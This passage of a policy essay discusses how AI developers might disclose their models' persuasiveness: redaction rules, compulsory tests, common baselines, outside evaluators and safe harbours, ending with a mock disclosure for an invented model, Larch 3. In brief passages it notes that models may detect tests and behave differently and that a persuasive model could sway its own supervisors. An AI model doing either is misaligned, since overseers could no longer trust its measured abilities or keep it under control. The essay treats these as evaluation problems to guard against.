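Kolt and colleagues propose sharing evidence of dangerous abilities, including manipulation, with other developers that also contribute. This makes sense for biological weapons, because no AI company wants its chatbot to be better at helping people make them. It is riskier for persuasion, because a rival could use the report to make its own model better at selling. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing developers' names from some of the reports that other companies and experts see. Researchers could still learn from an anonymous report, but a bank couldn't use it to choose a model.

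In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose two reports on the models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. The test scores that developers would report include persuasion, presumably because a model that can persuade its supervisors is harder to control.

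A developer can keep a study confidential without hiding that it exists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure:

- The researchers publish the code, the overall results and whatever data the law allows.
- They publish these but redact details that could help someone misuse a model.
- They share the sensitive material only with vetted people who can repeat the work.
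- They register the study and their reason for withholding material, then release it when the risk has fallen.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar compromise for outside reviews, in which a developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. In the pension case, the public would know that someone had studied fund choices and that the developer had withheld the findings.

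Any such system needs a rule on redactions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets one for the risk reports the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, prevent harm or preserve privacy, and the policy allows other reasons too.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of the redactions only if the report covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions. A reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic amended the policy later in April so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

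The thresholds in that policy cover weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, so it doesn't require Anthropic to report on persuasion. But its test for a serious redaction would work for persuasion too. For example, if the pension developer published the 42% but removed the 20% for the leaflet group, readers couldn't judge how persuasive the model was.

### Where developers and their critics stand

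In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) calls for a law that would make large developers test for catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the results and hire independent evaluators. Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but would have to say what kind of information they had removed. The proposed law covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It leaves out persuasion, although Anthropic tests models for influence campaigns. Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and that the list may need to change.

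Google aims to tell governments about models that reach its thresholds and pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google 43% for transparency about test results, because its framework let the company decide what to put in those reports and did not commit it to publishing them. Google did publish its results for Gemini 3 Pro, but it can stop publishing results. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its safety framework, and xAI is challenging compulsory disclosure in court.

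Critics outside the companies mostly want more than summaries. The campaigners, researchers and politicians who signed the open letter on the EU's AI Act want officials to check developers' results. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers, wants test reports to use a common format so that people can compare them.

Sceptics doubt that disclosure achieves much by itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws on training data and concludes that disclosure should give people information they can act on, that someone must verify and enforce it, and that it should change what developers do. An individual customer would often be unable to act on a persuasion score, which would be more useful to a bank or a regulator. The paper recommends that when public resources are limited, laws should empower intermediaries, such as private litigants, that can analyse the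 disclosed information.

### When the duty applies

Laws on advanced AI usually use computing power and money to decide which developers to cover. Anthropic's proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. But computing power is a poor guide to persuasiveness, and the harm depends on how many people talk to the model. A persuasion law could instead cover any developer whose models reach, say, a million people a month, including through other companies' products, as well as smaller developers that sell models specifically for persuasion. Like any disclosure law, it would miss a criminal who adapts an open model at home.

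The duty should include a short compulsory test, so that developers can't avoid it by not testing.

Models also change after release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that, starting in January 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to file transparency reports before they deploy new or modified models. Like the laws in California and New York, the Illinois law is about catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues would require a new report on internal models after any significant change in how a developer uses them, and at least every 90 days.

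A persuasion law could require a quick check after each substantial round of post-training. If about 400 people talked to each of two versions for 20 minutes, a developer could usually detect a 10-point difference. Participant pay would total about £3,200. The developer would need to run a full test only if the quick check showed a large change.

### What developers should measure

Before the full test, the developer should register its plan and list any earlier tests of the same model, so it can't report only the most convenient one.

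Every developer should also use the same baseline, since a result measured against flashcards can't be compared with one measured against a neutral conversation. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide gradual increases. If every release is 4 points more persuasive than the last, a study that can reliably detect only gaps of 10 points or more will usually find no significant difference, yet after five releases the model will be 20 points more persuasive than the original.

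One solution is for every developer to test its model against the same printed leaflet and the same older model, kept unchanged. Comparisons with the older model would show whether AI had become more persuasive over several years. But using the same comparisons would also make models easier to rank, which would increase any pressure on developers to compete for a high score.

The threshold should be public. Outsiders can't interpret "below our threshold" without it, and a fraudster gains almost nothing from knowing it.

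Developers also need a common way to report the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. A version for persuasion could specify the participants, instructions, comparison group and main outcome. Current reports are often much less complete. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published AI test results, mostly from automated benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Their system presents the same evidence differently to researchers and policy readers, and a persuasion report could do the same.

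### Why one score misleads

A single persuasiveness score hides differences that matter to the people using it. In a hypothetical comparison, Model A changes the investment choices of 20 people in every 100 and the political choices of 4. For Model B, the figures are 10 and 13. The models' averages are almost the same, at 12 and 11.5, but a bank should worry more about Model A and an election authority more about Model B.

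Results also vary by country, by the outcome researchers measure, and by the instructions models receive. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants were less likely than others to become more convinced about health and public policy, but more likely to commit to doing something. Chen and colleagues found that telling models to rely on facts made some more persuasive and others less so. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a detailed profile is more useful than one number.

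A score may also be too low because the model underperformed in the test. The developer may have given it poor instructions. Safety training may have held it back, as Akbulut and colleagues suspect it did in their health experiments, where participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable. Someone who got around that training might get a more persuasive model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how well their internal models detect tests.

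The Singapore Consensus concludes that current tests can't rule out a harmful ability. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can persuade people in the conditions of the test, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't. The developer should report how many sets of instructions it tried and whether it trained a version of the model specifically to persuade.

### Outside checks and lawsuits

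Someone other than the developer should repeat some of the tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs they examined had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Some of those gaps probably came from different test settings, not from mistakes or dishonesty, but someone who read only one report wouldn't have known that the results differed.

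Outside evaluators may depend on the companies that hire them. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", where a company looks for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Developers can give evaluators access before release. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that seeing a developer's own test results helps evaluators check its claims, but increases the risk of leaks.

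Developers may fear that an honest report will be used against them in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbours", rules that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. OpenAI has supported broader protection through an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm if a developer had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was weak and unlikely to pass. Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its framework that complying with a federal law shouldn't by itself give a company immunity.

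Developers shouldn't get broad immunity in exchange for disclosing how persuasive their models are. A developer could publish the companion study, keep selling a model that leads people to skip their medication, and owe nothing to Dana. A narrower rule could bar fines based only on a model's high score, while still letting injured people obtain the study and sue. Developers would still have some reasons to avoid testing, which is another argument for making the test compulsory.

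### A disclosure for an invented model

Larch 3, the new model in the pension study, replaces Larch 2. Suppose a law with these rules is in force. The developer has repeated the study with an extra group that talks to the common older model, and has run two more tests. Each group has 500 people.

The confidential and public versions of its report both begin with the share of people who did what the model or leaflet promoted:

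| Test | Leaflet | Common older model | Larch 2 | Larch 3 | Larch 3's lead over the leaflet (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the expensive fund, Britain | 20% | 27% | 30% | 42% | 22 points (16 to 28) |
| Chose the expensive fund, India | 26% | 30% | 33% | 38% | 12 points (6 to 18) |
| Signed a petition, Britain | 24% | 27% | 28% | 29% | 5 points (−0.5 to 10.5) |

The rest of the page differs between the two versions:

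| Item | Confidential version for the regulator | Public version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Three full plans, filed before the tests began; data from two earlier pilots | Dates and main outcomes of the three tests; a note that two pilots took place |
| Participants | Data on all 6,000 people, without names | 6,000 paid adults, 500 in each group |
| Instructions | Full text of the 12 sets tried in the pilots, with the result for each | Promote one option without inventing facts; the tests used the most persuasive of 12 sets |
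| How Larch 3 argued, British fund test | All transcripts | 74% of checkable claims were accurate; 9% of replies used a listed manipulative tactic |
| Results by age, British fund test | 54% of people over 65 chose the expensive fund, against 39% of younger people | Redacted because it could help someone choose targets |
| Version without safety training | 47% chose the expensive fund in Britain | Tested; the regulator has the result |
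| Alert threshold | 20 points above the leaflet; unchanged since Larch 2 | The same |
| Response | Text of a new instruction for financial services, with the retest data | Larch 3 crossed the threshold in the British fund test. Financial services must now instruct it to state all fees. In a retest, 29% chose the expensive fund, against 21% after the leaflet |
| Outside check | The evaluators' full report | Evaluators chosen by the regulator repeated the British fund test and found 40% for Larch 3, against 21% for the leaflet |
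| Limits | The same as the public version, with a list of known flaws in the method | Ten-minute text conversations, with choices measured immediately; no test of voice, long-term use or health advice |

The bank would get the public version and the text of the instruction about fees. It could see that the instruction cut Larch 3's lead over the leaflet from 22 points to 8, and could test whether the instruction worked as well in its own service. The regulator could ask the bank how many of its older customers were buying the expensive fund. A fraudster reading the public version would learn that Larch 3 is good at selling funds in Britain, but not which instructions worked best or that people over 65 were the easiest to persuade.
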